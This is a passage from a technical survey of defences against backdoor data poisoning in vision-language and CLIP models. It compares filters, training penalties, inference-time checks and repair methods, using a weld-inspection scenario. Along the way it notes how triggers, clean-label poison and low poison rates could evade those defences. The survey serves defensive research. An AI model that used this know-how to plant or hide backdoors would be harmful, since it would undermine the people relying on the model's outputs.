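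The number of missed samples doesn't explain the remaining ASR. LLaVA's training data still contained 197 poisoned captions, yet the model almost never responded to the trigger, which fits *BackdoorVLM*'s finding that 200 samples with a small patch had little effect. InternVL's data still contained about two poisoned satellite images, and the model responded to the trigger 7.18% of the time. Two samples in 9,000 are unlikely to have caused that. If the second run continued from the poisoned weights, InternVL may not have unlearned all of the backdoor. Its learning rate was a fifth of LLaVA's, so it would also have unlearned more slowly.

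The entropy level that indicates poison differs between datasets. When Rong and colleagues fitted two groups to the entropy values, the F1 score for finding the poison was between 87% and nearly 100%, but it fell to between 27% and 72% when they used a fixed cut-off of 4.5 instead. The rule for choosing layers tolerated some variation, but a minimum score of 3 would have selected no layers.

On the science questions, BYE still reduced the ASR to 0.19% when the square trigger appeared in random places and to 0.04% when a checkerboard replaced it. Scattering several patches over each picture, a simple way for an attacker to spread out the model's attention, reduced recall to 88.6% and left an ASR of 1.16%. For both the checkerboard and the scattered patches, BYE also removed about 150 clean samples.

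Clean samples can also produce low entropy. A model trained to inspect welds should concentrate on a hairline crack, so BYE might discard some of the photographs that the operator most needs. None of the four datasets consists mainly of such images, where a single tiny detail determines the answer.

### Attention divided three ways

TCAP, which Liu and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, ignores where in the picture the model looks. It divides the input into the system instructions, the image and the user's text, and adds up the attention that each part receives. The system instructions here include the special tokens that mark whose turn it is to speak. For one head, the three shares are

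$$\alpha=(\alpha_{\text{sys}},\ \alpha_{\text{vis}},\ \alpha_{\text{txt}})$$

and once again TCAP records them when the model is about to begin its answer.

Liu and colleagues found that triggers changed these shares sharply in a few heads in the deeper layers. Attention shifted from the system instructions to the image in some heads and in the opposite direction in others. In an invented example, one head might normally give 0.60 of its attention to the instructions, 0.25 to the image and 0.15 to the third part, but change to 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 when the photograph contains the trigger. Another might go from 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 to 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10. Averaging the two heads would hide most of the change, so TCAP examines each head separately.

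It uses only α_sys to find the poison, because the system instructions are the one part that stays the same in every sample. For each head in the last eight layers, TCAP fits mixtures of one to five bell curves to the samples' values of α_sys and chooses the number of curves with a standard statistical criterion. It then treats a minority of the curves as suspicious and the rest as normal, and scores the head by

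$$\frac{1}{\text{overlap}+\varepsilon}$$

where the overlap is the area that the two sets of curves share and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An overlap of 0.02 gives a score of about 50, and an overlap of 0.2 gives about 5. The ten highest-scoring heads then vote on every sample.

TCAP combines the heads' votes with a method designed for human annotators who make different mistakes. Unlike a simple majority vote, this method gives reliable heads more influence than unreliable ones. It starts with a guess about which samples are poisoned, estimates each head's error rates from that guess, uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats. TCAP then removes the samples whose estimated probability of being poisoned is above one half.

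### Five image triggers and two text triggers

Liu and colleagues ran both filters on the 6,218 science questions with 10% poison. The table shows the F1 score (%) for finding the poisoned samples, with BYE first and TCAP second.

| Trigger | InternVL2.5-8B | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 97.87 / 100.00 | 6.71 / 99.92 | 25.05 / 96.43 |
| Faint second image | 0.00 / 98.34 | 2.82 / 98.85 | 15.88 / 95.04 |
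| Regular wave | 9.94 / 92.11 | 7.72 / 89.74 | 9.80 / 86.81 |
| Slight warping | 4.01 / 99.20 | 8.44 / 81.64 | 16.64 / 93.41 |
| Changed image frequencies | 9.58 / 85.24 | 9.20 / 88.23 | 17.30 / 82.93 |

BYE failed on every trigger that covered the whole picture. The entropy formula gives a low value when attention is concentrated on a few image tokens, and a model can find a small patch that way. But it can detect a trigger that covers the whole picture with its attention spread over all the tokens, so the entropy doesn't have to fall.

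On LLaVA-NeXT, the faint second image raised the entropy instead of lowering it. The two entropy groups separated poisoned from clean data almost perfectly, but BYE assumes that the lower group is the poisoned one. The published precision and recall imply that it discarded about nine tenths of the training set and that almost everything it kept was poisoned. After retraining, the model answered none of the clean questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer every time the trigger appeared.

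BYE also failed on the small patch in the two newer models. On Qwen3-VL, it found 99.87% of the poison but also removed about two thirds of the clean samples. On LLaVA-NeXT, it removed about 12% of all samples but found only 7.4% of the poison, which is worse than choosing at random. Liu and colleagues suggest that recent models don't necessarily focus on a patch the way LLaVA-1.5 does. They were testing a competitor to their own method, but a faulty copy of BYE is unlikely to explain these failures, because their version scored 97.87% on InternVL2.5, a model that Rong and colleagues had also used.

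TCAP misses some poisoned samples despite its high F1 scores. On Qwen3-VL, it missed 7% of the samples with the faint second image, or about 44 of 622, and the ASR after retraining was 15.62%. In the other 14 combinations of model and dataset tested with that trigger, the ASR was at most 6.17%. For the other four triggers, Liu and colleagues report only detection results, not the ASR after retraining, although TCAP missed a larger share of the poison in several of those tests. On LLaVA-NeXT, for instance, it missed about 185 of the 622 warped images.

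They also tried two text triggers. One was a greeting at the start of the question, and TCAP found every sample that contained it, with all three models. The other was a particular sentence structure in a set of yes-or-no questions about pictures. TCAP reduced this trigger's ASR to 0.00% on Qwen3-VL and 6.77% on LLaVA-NeXT, but only to 23.93% on InternVL2.5. BYE isn't designed for text triggers, since it measures only how attention is spread over the picture.

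The choice of ten heads matters a lot for the harder triggers. On LLaVA-NeXT with the regular wave, the F1 score was 1.43% with six heads, 62.10% with eight, 89.74% with ten and 79.66% with twelve. Searching all the layers instead of the last eight reduced the score to 13.73%. Liu and colleagues could compare these settings because they knew which samples were poisoned. A defender wouldn't know this, and would have to assume that the same settings suit another model and task.

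### Does an attack have to change attention?

A trigger can change the answer only if information about it reaches the place where the model writes that answer, and in these models attention carries all the information that passes between tokens. But the attention weights are only part of what a head passes on. Its output is

$$o=\sum_t a_t v_t$$

where v_t is a vector computed from token t. An attack can change the vectors and leave the weights alone.

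Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its attention on the image token with the crack and 0.3 on the rest of the weld, and each vector is a single number that measures evidence of a defect. If the crack's token has the value 1 and the rest has 0, the output is 0.7. If a trigger changes the crack's value to −1, the output becomes −0.7, although the attention weights stay the same. This change could happen inside the vision encoder, which mixes information between parts of the picture before the language model receives it. *BackdoorVLM* showed that training the encoder alone can create a backdoor.

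Both papers show that attention changed in the attacks they tried, but those attacks were unusual because every poisoned sample had the same conspicuous phrase as its answer. Anyone who sorted the training answers by frequency would have found all the poison without training a model. This doesn't invalidate the attention measurements, but neither paper tests a case where the owner would need them.

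The fixed phrase might even cause part of the signal that TCAP detects. In the science set, the system prompt is an instruction to reply with the letter of the correct option, and the attacker's phrase breaks it. A model might well attend differently to an instruction about the form of its answer when it is about to break that instruction. Liu and colleagues suggest that the backdoor suppresses the system instructions to get past safety limits, but the system prompts they list for their five datasets concern only the answer's form and content. In the weld set, by contrast, the attacker's answer is "no defect", which the model also gives correctly for hundreds of clean photographs. Repeating the science test with an ordinary option letter as the attacker's answer would show how much of the signal remains without the fixed phrase.

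Poisoned samples are harder to detect when their answers fit the picture. Tran and Nguyen claim that Phantasia, whose trigger makes the model answer a different question, evades defences based on attention. Their evidence is example attention maps in which the model attends to a surfer while writing "ride" and to the sea while writing "waves". They didn't run BYE or TCAP. BYE examines attention before the first word of the answer, whereas the maps show attention at later words. TCAP compares attention to the image with attention to the rest of the input, but the maps cover only the image. The maps also can't reveal attention to a "trigger region", because the trigger is noise that covers the whole picture.

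TCAP's general approach might detect Phantasia, because the model no longer needs the user's question when the image contains the noise, and some attention heads might therefore attend to that question less. But TCAP votes only on the share of attention that goes to the system instructions, so it might miss such a change. Phantasia's training also matches the model's attention to a teacher model's, which a dishonest contractor who only supplies photographs can't arrange. If the attacker instead delivers a finished model, the buyer may have no training set to filter.

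Clean-label poison is even harder for these methods to detect. *Shadowcast* alters a photograph of a sound weld until its features nearly match those of a cracked weld. The fine-tuned model will therefore probably attend to the altered photograph in much the same way as to a real photograph of a cracked weld and, if the attack succeeds, answer "no defect" for both. Any difference in attention would then separate photographs with the features of a cracked weld from those with the features of a sound one, and the first group would include every unaltered photograph of a crack as well as the poison.

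Neither paper tests a clean-label attack, and Li and colleagues' main comparison of filters leaves out both BYE and TCAP. The reasoning behind TraceGuard implies that unusual attention reliably indicates poison only if removing it would also weaken the attack. The scattered patches in Rong and colleagues' paper are a small test of this. A stronger test would let an attacker who controls only the data choose triggers specifically for their small effect on attention.

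### Smaller sets and lower rates

The main results in both papers come from training sets of 6,218 to 10,000 samples, 10% of them poisoned. The appendices to the May 2025 version of BYE test other triggers, thresholds and ways of grouping the samples, but always with a 10% poison rate. TCAP's appendix varies the rate from 5% to 20%, on one model and one dataset. At 5%, TCAP found all the samples with a small patch and 82.35% of those with the regular wave.

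Liu and colleagues call 5% an extremely low rate, but it amounts to 311 poisoned samples in that set. Neither paper reports a test on a few hundred samples or at a rate near 1%, so their results don't show whether either filter would find the 20 poisoned photographs in the weld set. Both filters would have to detect a separate group of only 20 photographs in the attention figures.

TCAP's way of scoring heads could cause problems when few samples are poisoned. A head scores higher when its suspicious and normal groups overlap less, and the overlap can't be larger than the suspicious group itself. If the suspicious group contains 1% of the samples, the overlap is at most 0.01 and the score is about 100 or more, whether those samples are poisoned or are just odd photographs taken in bad light. A head that separates a poisoned group of 10% with an overlap of 0.02 scores only 50. When poison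 is rare, heads that pick out unusual but harmless samples may therefore compete for the ten places with heads that pick out the poison.

Neither paper tests a training set without poison. BYE would remove nothing if no layer reached its minimum score, but a clean set can also form two groups, for example when half the photographs are close-ups. TCAP always selects the ten highest-scoring heads, however low their scores are. The weld operator doesn't know whether the contractor is honest, so they would need to know how many photographs each filter removes from a clean set.

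Neither filter can be applied directly to CLIP, which takes no system instructions and generates no text, so there is no first token to examine. A classifier built from a few images per class on a frozen encoder may also have no fine-tuned network to inspect.

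## Can fine-tuning be changed so that poison does not take hold?

Filters can leave enough poison behind for an attack to succeed. A developer can instead train on the suspect data in a way that makes the trigger harder to learn. Most such methods rely on small changes to the input. For example, covering a corner of a photograph of a cracked weld, or shifting its colours, still leaves the crack recognisable but may spoil a trigger.

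### Comparing two views of a photograph

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, train the model on two views of every image, the original x and an altered copy x′. To make x′, they choose a random area covering 1% to 5% of the image and mask it, fill it with noise, or shuffle its contents. The question and the answer stay the same.

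The model processes both views, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2^2+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}\cos(p_t,p'_t)+\lambda_3\,\mathbb{E}\max(0,H_0-H_t)$$

where 𝔼 is an average over the batch and the three λs set how much each added term counts. The first term is the ordinary loss on the answer. In the second, φ is the model's internal representation at a middle layer, and the term penalises any difference between the two views there. This should stop the model from relying on a small area of the image.

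The third term compares p_t and p′_t, the model's probabilities for every possible token at position t of the answer under each of the two views, and penalises similarity between them. Fang and colleagues reason that a normal answer varies a little when the image changes, whereas a backdoored model gives the attacker's answer with the same confidence for both views.

Pushing outputs apart could make the model overconfident in places, so the last term penalises the model when the entropy H_t of its output falls below a minimum, H₀. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. If H₀ were 0.2, the term would penalise a model choosing between two tokens whenever it gave one of them a probability above about 95%.

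The third term is questionable for short answers. Suppose the weld model assigns "defect" a probability of 98% for an ordinary photograph of a crack and 97% for the altered view. The cosine similarity of the two outputs is almost 1, so the term penalises a correct and stable answer as heavily as a backdoored one. Normal outputs can vary more when the task is captioning.

The gradient of cosine similarity is close to zero when two outputs are nearly identical, although Fang and colleagues say it is unusually strong. If θ is the angle between the outputs, the slope is −sin θ, which is zero when they match exactly. The term therefore has the least effect on the samples it is meant to correct.

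### Six attacks, partly suppressed

They tested the method on three generative VLMs, with 5% of the training set poisoned. The paper's "two tasks" are both captioning, on the COCO and Flickr30k datasets. An attack succeeded if the caption contained the word "banana". The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on COCO, in per cent.

| Trigger | OpenFlamingo, undefended | OpenFlamingo, defended | Otter, defended | BLIP-2, defended |
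|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 98.9 | 48.7 | 55.0 | 52.1 |
| Faint second image (Blended) | 98.5 | 58.6 | 60.4 | 58.1 |
| Low image frequencies (LowFrequency) | 98.9 | 38.7 | 42.8 | 40.1 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 96.7 | 45.8 | 48.4 | 46.2 |
| Pattern that varies by image (InputAware) | 98.1 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 30.6 |
| Image and text together (DualKey) | 98.9 | 30.7 | 35.3 | 34.0 |

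On Flickr30k, the defended OpenFlamingo still responded to between 32.3% and 60.8% of triggered images. An attacker who can put a mark on several welds would get some of them past a model defended this way. The defence also makes captions worse when there is no attack. Training on clean data with the extra terms lowered the CIDEr caption score from 98.9 to 89.4 on COCO and from 86.6 to 78.5 on Flickr30k.

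Against the small patch on COCO, the second term alone reduced the ASR from 98.1% to 65.6%. Adding the third term lowered it to 53.7%, and the entropy term lowered it further to 48.7%. Fang and colleagues call the third term the core of the method, but about two thirds of the total reduction came before they added it.

They conclude that the method works at very low poison rates and even against a single poisoned sample, but they tested it only at a rate of 5%. Li and colleagues list the same training set, LADD, for VL-Trojan, where 58 poisoned samples made up 0.25% of the set. On that basis, 5% would be about 1,160 samples.

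### RobustIT

Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, had already used a penalty much like Fang's second term. Their method, RobustIT, is for models in which the developer freezes the image encoder and the main language-model layers, and trains only the vectors that represent words and the connector between the encoder and the language model.

RobustIT has two parts. The first makes an altered image x′ by changing the colours or mirroring the picture, and an altered question q′ by dropping words or replacing them with synonyms. It then adds

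$$\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert_2^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert e(q)-e(q')\rVert_2^2\big)$$

to the ordinary loss, where h is the connector's output, e is the representation of the question, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the connector has to produce nearly the same output with and without a change that spoils the trigger, it can't pass on much information about the trigger. It may also lose information that matters. Dropping "no" or "not" can reverse a question, and mirroring a picture swaps left and right.

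The second part switches off some of the channels, or individual features, that carry information about the image. RobustIT averages each channel's absolute value over a batch, keeps a running average across batches, and switches off the half of the channels with the highest averages. Xun and colleagues argue that triggers cause abnormally high values, so switching off these channels should suppress the triggers.

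That explanation is doubtful when poison is rare. Suppose a channel has a value of 1 on clean images and 10 on poisoned ones. If 1% of the images are poisoned, its average is only 1.09, so a harmless channel with a steady value of 1.5 would be switched off first. The published formulas also take these averages from the frozen encoder's output, which doesn't change when the connector learns a backdoor.

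Xun and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data with seven attacks and tested a small model, Otter, on captions. After ordinary training, the attack success rate on Flickr30k ranged from 13.9% for a simple patch to 99.0% for a combined image and text trigger. RobustIT reduced the range to 0.0–3.4%. On COCO, the rate with RobustIT was at most 1.1%, about the same as for a model trained without poison. Caption scores generally stayed the same or rose with RobustIT, and the CIDEr score on clean Flickr30k data rose from 36.1 to 54.1.

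They also tried each part separately, against VL-Trojan on COCO:

| Training | ASR (%) | CIDEr | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.92 | 69.2 | 1,206 |
| Switching off channels only | 7.96 | 74.8 | 1,203 |
| Penalty on altered inputs only | 3.28 | 67.1 | 1,359 |
| Both | 0.58 | 74.4 | 1,373 |

Either part was enough to stop most attacks, and the two together took 14% more training time. But the ASR and CIDEr in the second row match those from a test of a setting at which the running average never updates, so the same channels stay off throughout training, whatever the data contains. The row is therefore not evidence that RobustIT finds the channels that respond to a trigger. The setting that Xun and colleagues recommend did only slightly better, with an ASR of 6.98%. Switching off any half of the channels might work about as well, because less information reaches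 the language model.

All seven attacks predate RobustIT. An attacker who expected the alterations might choose a trigger that survives them. Similarly, *Shadowcast* became more effective in most tests when its images were designed to account for the trainer's processing.

### RobustIT on nine other set-ups

Li and colleagues compared RobustIT with their own filter, TraceGuard, on nine attacks. The table shows how much RobustIT changed each attack's success and the model's clean performance, in percentage points.

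| Attack | Change in attack success | Change in clean performance |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | −89.50 | −13.67 |
| MP-Nav | −94.33 | −36.83 |
| BadMLLM | −5.60 | −0.83 |
| VL-Trojan | −96.56 | −92.40 |
| TrojVLM | −69.92 | +0.78 |
| BadSem | −62.80 | −0.67 |
| TokenSwap | −40.47 | −12.47 |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | −68.45 | −80.60 |
| CBV | −4.40 | +2.40 |

On MP-Nav, RobustIT stopped the attack slightly better than the filter did but lost more than twice as much clean performance. Li and colleagues' undefended model had a clean accuracy of 88.33% in a related test, so a loss of 36.83 points would leave 51.5%.

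On Concept-Guided Backdoor, the filter raised clean performance by 19.40 points, while RobustIT lowered it by 80.60. If both defences started from the same undefended model, that model must have scored 80.60%, since no score can go above 100% or below zero, and RobustIT must have reduced its score to zero. On VL-Trojan, RobustIT's clean score can't have been above 7.6%. A model that has stopped doing its task also stops producing the attacker's answer, so the fall in ASR is weak evidence that RobustIT works in these two cases.

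These results conflict with Xun and colleagues' own test of VL-Trojan on Flickr30k, in which RobustIT raised the CIDEr score from 38.9 to 41.3. Li and colleagues used each defence's published settings, and RobustIT's came from experiments with Otter. Switching off half the channels could do far more damage in a model with a different connector than in Otter. Li and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method. Tuning RobustIT for each model would show whether the damage is avoidable. Until then, a weld operator can't assume that the published settings will work on another VLM.

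### Tying parts of an image to words

An earlier idea for dual encoders was to train the model to ignore parts of an image unrelated to its caption. *Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) uses a language model to list the visual details each caption implies, such as the paws and teeth of a dog. Training then matches small regions of the image to those details. It penalises attention to regions that match none of them and gives less weight to image-caption pairs that match poorly overall.

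A pasted patch would match no detail and would cover a different part of the animal in each picture, so the model should have trouble linking it to the attacker's caption. But noise spread over the whole picture gives the model no separate region to ignore.

Ishmam and Thomas report that their defence, Semantic Shield, protects models much better than earlier defences did. Li and colleagues found much less protection when they tested it against six attacks. Its best result was against BadCLIP++, where it cut attack success by 27.0 points but also lowered clean performance by 23.6 points. It had no effect on one attack and made two others more successful, one of them by 24.6 points.

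### Simpler changes to training

Ordinary augmentation trains the model on altered copies of its training images without adding a penalty. Results from the two consistency penalties above don't show the effect of augmentation alone, because those penalties also force the model's internal representations to match. The closest direct evidence is that random resizing and cropping didn't stop *Shadowcast*.

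Freezing components helps only against weak triggers. With the encoder and main language-model layers frozen and a poison rate of 1%, Xun and colleagues' simple patch had an attack success rate of 13.9% on Flickr30k and 15.6% on COCO. With the same parts frozen, VL-Trojan reached 97.2% on Flickr30k and 99.1% on COCO.

No published experiment appears to test whether stopping training early prevents a backdoor in a VLM. *Shadowcast* and Souly and colleagues' attacks on text models needed only one pass over the data. Lowering the learning rate did not prevent Souly and colleagues' attacks, though they needed more poisoned samples.

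A limit on how many samples each contributor can supply would cap the number of poisoned samples, provided that one person can't pose as several contributors. No one seems to have measured its effect on VLM fine-tuning either.

### Checking the question after training

A provider can also leave training unchanged and look for triggers when people use the model. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026), which has the same lead author as BYE, proposes a method of this kind for fine-tuning services, called Trap on Text (ToT). ToT doesn't remove the backdoor or stop it from forming.

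ToT runs the model twice on each image and question, the second time with every token of the question replaced by a random one. A normal model's answer should change and its confidence should fall, because the second question is meaningless. If a trigger in the image controls the answer, scrambling the question should make little difference.

The method first checks whether the two answers share a phrase of at least a set length. If they do, it compares H(a) and H(a′), the average entropy of the model's token probabilities in the two answers, and flags the image when

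$$|H(a)-H(a')|<\tau$$

where τ is a threshold chosen in advance. The provider can then withhold the answer.

Rong and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B on science and diagram questions, with 10% of the training set poisoned. Whether the trigger was a small patch or a faint second image, ToT reduced ASRs from at least 91% to at most 0.30%, and clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.01 points. Three older methods, which try to clean the image before the model receives it, left ASRs of at least 69% in every test.

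At a poison rate of 1%, the ASR with ToT was 4.77% for the patch and 1.67% for the second image. Rong and colleagues don't give the undefended rates for those models, so it's unclear how much of the low ASR was due to ToT and how much to a weaker backdoor. They also tested ToT against an attacker who varied the wording of the target answer, and it still cut the ASR from 97.67% to 3.78% for the patch.

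These tests suit ToT because the attacker's answer was always a refusal, whereas a correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter, too short to contain a long repeated phrase. In the weld set, every photograph could have the same question, so the fine-tuned model might learn to answer from the picture alone. It would then answer "defect" for an ordinary cracked weld even when the question was nonsense, and ToT could wrongly treat this as a sign of a trigger. Raising the minimum phrase length would avoid these false alarms, but ToT would then miss the attacker's "no defect".

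ToT should be better suited to Phantasia, because scrambling the user's question might leave the model's answer to the attacker's question unchanged. Rong and colleagues didn't test this. ToT would miss a trigger in the question, because replacing the words would remove it. It would probably miss *Shadowcast* too, because the poisoned model misidentifies what is in the image but may still attend to the question.

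### What each method needs

None of these four methods needs a trusted clean dataset or a known trigger, but each makes assumptions about how the attack works.

| Method | Access to the model | Extra computation | Assumption about the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-view framework | Internal features and outputs during training | About twice as much for training | The attacker's answer stays the same when a small area changes |
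| RobustIT | Connector and word vectors during training | 14% more training time | Recolouring, mirroring or rewording disrupts the trigger |
| Semantic Shield | Attention and image features during training | A language model lists details for every caption | The trigger is in a region unrelated to the caption |
| ToT | Answers and token probabilities during use | A second answer to every question | An image trigger overrides the question |

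Customers of a fine-tuning service would have to rely on the provider to apply the first three, as with BYE and TCAP. They could run ToT themselves only if the service returned the probabilities along with the answer.

Choosing a defence's settings can require knowing the trigger, even when running the defence does not. Xun and colleagues chose RobustIT's penalty strength and the share of channels to keep by comparing ASRs, which they could measure because they had planted the trigger themselves. With half the channels kept, changing α from 2 to 1 or 3 lowered the CIDEr score from 74.4 to about 66, while the ASR stayed at or below 1.50%. The weld operator could detect that loss of quality on clean photographs but could not measure the ASR for an unknown mark.

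## Can a few clean examples repair a poisoned model?

The plant operator might drop the contractor and photograph some welds with a trusted colleague. Those photographs would be clean, but the CLIP model that the operator downloads to train on them might contain a backdoor that someone planted before publishing the model. The operator would then have no poisoned data to filter, only a suspect model and a few examples known to be good.

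### Why clean training leaves the trigger alone

Training on clean photographs has little effect on a backdoor, for the same reason that a backdoor is easy to plant. In the one-score model described earlier, clean photographs have almost no component along δ, the direction that the mark adds, so training on them barely changes w·δ. The model gets better at recognising cracks but still passes any weld with the mark.

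LoRA makes this worse because it freezes the backdoored weights, and the small matrices it adds have to counteract them. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, tested this only on language models. They backdoored BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, then fine-tuned them on clean text-classification data. After LoRA training, the ASR was still 84.2% to 100%. Full fine-tuning did better but was unreliable, with ASRs from 9.4% to 100%.

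Their explanation concerns the size and direction of the update. For a single layer with weights W₀ + sBA, they derive a value of the scale s above which the correct answer beats the attacker's:

$$s^{*}=\frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}}-\rho_{\text{tr}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_{BA}}$$

Here σ₀ and σ_BA are the most that each matrix can stretch a vector. The strength of the trigger's push towards the attacker's answer is ρ_bd, the update's push towards the correct answer is ρ_cl, and ρ_tr is how much the trigger can disturb that second push. In an invented example with ρ_bd = 0.6, ρ_cl = 0.5, ρ_tr = 0.1 and original weights that stretch vectors 20 times as much as the update, s would have to exceed 30. (As printed, one assumption makes ρ_bd a minimum for the trigger's push, where the result needs a maximum. The formula is correct if ρ_bd is the exact strength.)

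Luong and Chen found that LoRA's updates are far smaller than the original weights. Their remedy, RoRA, switches off a random tenth of the original weights during training, so the update has to learn more of the task. It also penalises overlap between the update and the main directions of the original weights. After training, it enlarges the update to match the original weights in size. On two sentiment datasets, RoRA cut the attack success rate for BERT and RoBERTa to between 1.5% and 17.1%. On a grammar dataset, a trigger sentence still worked 60.1% of the time on BERT and 74.9% on RoBERTa.

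The settings matter too. In one test, the attack success rate was 2.3% after switching off 10% of LLaMA's weights, but 54.1% after switching off only 5%. As with RobustIT, a real defender couldn't measure this difference.

A generative VLM contains a language model, so LoRA could plausibly leave a backdoor in place there too. But RoRA's results come from text classification, and if a backdoored vision encoder stays frozen, updating the language model does not change it.

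### CleanCLIP and its successor

Most work on repairing dual encoders uses CleanCLIP, a method from 2023, as a baseline. CleanCLIP fine-tunes the whole model on clean image-text pairs with CLIP's usual loss and a second loss that trains the model to match each image and each text with an altered copy of itself. The second loss makes each encoder learn from its own kind of data, which should weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's caption.

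In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein argue that this works only when the alterations resemble the trigger. CleanCLIP's alterations probably include something like random noise. It cut the ASR from 99.2% to 14.5% for a patch of noise, but only from 99.8% to 62.3% for a patch with a regular pattern. Giving the second loss up to 1,000 times its usual weight didn't help. A higher learning rate lowered the patterned patch's ASR to 16.8%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 53.0% to 49.8%. Singh and colleagues conclude that CleanCLIP works by changing the model's weights a lot, and that the second loss contributes little.

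Their own method, PAR, does this moving deliberately. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(S_{\text{image}}+S_{\text{text}}\big)$$

where each S is the average squared distance between the vectors of the model in training and those of the poisoned model. Each S counts only while it is at most 2.15, out of a possible 4. That limit corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about −0.08, so the new vectors end up roughly at right angles to the old ones. From then on, only the ordinary loss remains and the model recovers its accuracy.

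PAR left an ASR of 6.3% for the noise patch and 42.4% for the patterned one, and clean accuracy fell by four to five points. PAR needs a lot of data, though. Singh and colleagues used 250,000 clean pairs, which they call a small set. That is small compared with CLIP's 400 million pairs, but 250 times the size of the weld set. The pairs don't have to be real. With 250,000 computer-generated pairs, the ASR for the patterned patch on another CLIP model was 15.9%, compared with 50.1% with real pairs, with a loss of 4.4 points of clean accuracy.

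The hardest attack to defend against in these papers is Siyuan Liang and others' BadCLIP, which poisons contrastive training. Singh and colleagues tuned CleanCLIP's learning rate and batch size before testing it against BadCLIP, and it left an ASR of 40.1%. In the three studies below, it left between 75% and 95%. A large improvement over CleanCLIP may therefore partly reflect how carefully CleanCLIP was tuned.

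### Pushing away everything the task doesn't need

Repulsive visual prompt tuning (RVPT) needs much less data. In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) start by observing that small changes to a picture move CLIP's image vectors too easily. They measure this by the cosine similarity between the vectors of a picture x and its changed version x + δ, for many kinds of δ. The similarity was much lower in CLIP's deeper layers than in those of a classifier trained only on ImageNet. They suggest that CLIP has learned to represent many details that a particular task doesn't need, which gives a trigger more ways to change the image vector.

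RVPT proceeds as follows:

1. The defender freezes the backdoored model and inserts a set of learnable vectors into the later layers of its image encoder.
2. Each clean, labelled image goes through the encoder twice, with and without the added vectors.
3. Training adjusts only the added vectors, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\cos(c_d,o_d)$$

Here c_d and o_d are the image's vectors at the d-th of the D affected layers, with and without the added vectors respectively. The first term, an ordinary classification loss, preserves whatever helps to tell the classes apart. The second pushes the encoder away from its old behaviour at each of these layers. In the weld model, the first term would preserve the appearance of a crack but not the mark, because no clean photograph contains the mark.

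This reasoning is not a proof, because a vector can change direction without losing any information, but the measurements support it. After RVPT, small changes moved the image vectors much less, and the model correctly classified 53.9% of pictures with BadCLIP's trigger, up from 0.2%. A CLIP model without a backdoor classified 55.3% correctly.

RVPT tunes a number of parameters equal to 0.27% of CLIP's. Zhang and colleagues report that it reduces BadCLIP's ASR on ImageNet from 89.70% to 2.76%, but 89.70% is the ASR after the CleanCLIP defence. With no defence the ASR was 99.83%, so RVPT's reduction is larger than that comparison suggests. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 61.33% to 61.81%.

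The RVPT experiments used 16 clean images per class, which is 16,000 for ImageNet but only 592 for a set of 37 cat and dog breeds. On the breeds, RVPT cut the attack success rates of three simpler attacks from at least 86.8% to at most 1.6%. On ImageNet, one image per class almost stopped two simple attacks, but it took eight per class to bring BadCLIP's success rate below 5%. The weld operator has only two classes, so 16 images per class would total 32 photographs, which may be too few for the encoder to learn which features to keep.

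Discarding what a task doesn't need makes the model less accurate on images unlike those used for tuning. After RVPT on ImageNet, the BadCLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, fell from 30.8% to 16.8%. Accuracy could similarly fall for an operator who later photographs a new type of weld.

### Finding the trigger first

RVPT doesn't try to discover the trigger. Other methods reconstruct something that acts like it and train the model to ignore the reconstruction.

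*Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and learns a new text prompt for each class. For each clean picture, it finds the wrong class that the model scores highest. It then adds noise that moves the picture's vector away from its original position and towards the vector of a real picture from that class. Finally, it tunes the class prompts so that the noisy picture is no longer assigned to the wrong class and clean pictures keep their labels. Across seven attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 0.39% and clean accuracy averaged 58.86%.

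Because the image encoder is unchanged, it still produces the attacker's vectors when the trigger appears. The repair works only with the new prompts. If someone builds the same encoder into a generative VLM, that model will contain the backdoor too.

InverTune changes the encoder itself. Sun, Li and colleagues, in *InverTune*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, set out three steps.

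To find the attacker's target, the defender searches for a single faint pattern that makes the model misclassify as many pictures as possible, without specifying the wrong answer. In a backdoored model, the easiest wrong answer to induce is usually the attacker's target. In the BadCLIP test, where the target was "mushroom", the model gave that answer for 6 of 50,000 clean pictures without the pattern and 48,623 with it.

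**Reconstruct a trigger.** The defender now looks for a small patch or pattern that produces the target. For a picture x, a mask m and a pattern t, the altered picture is

$$\tilde{x}=m\odot t+(1-m)\odot x$$

so the pattern replaces the picture where m is 1 and leaves it alone where m is 0. The search rewards a match with the word "mushroom" and penalises large masks, visible changes and large shifts in the image vector. The result need not look like the attacker's trigger. For BadCLIP, it produced the target 89.7% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the real one.

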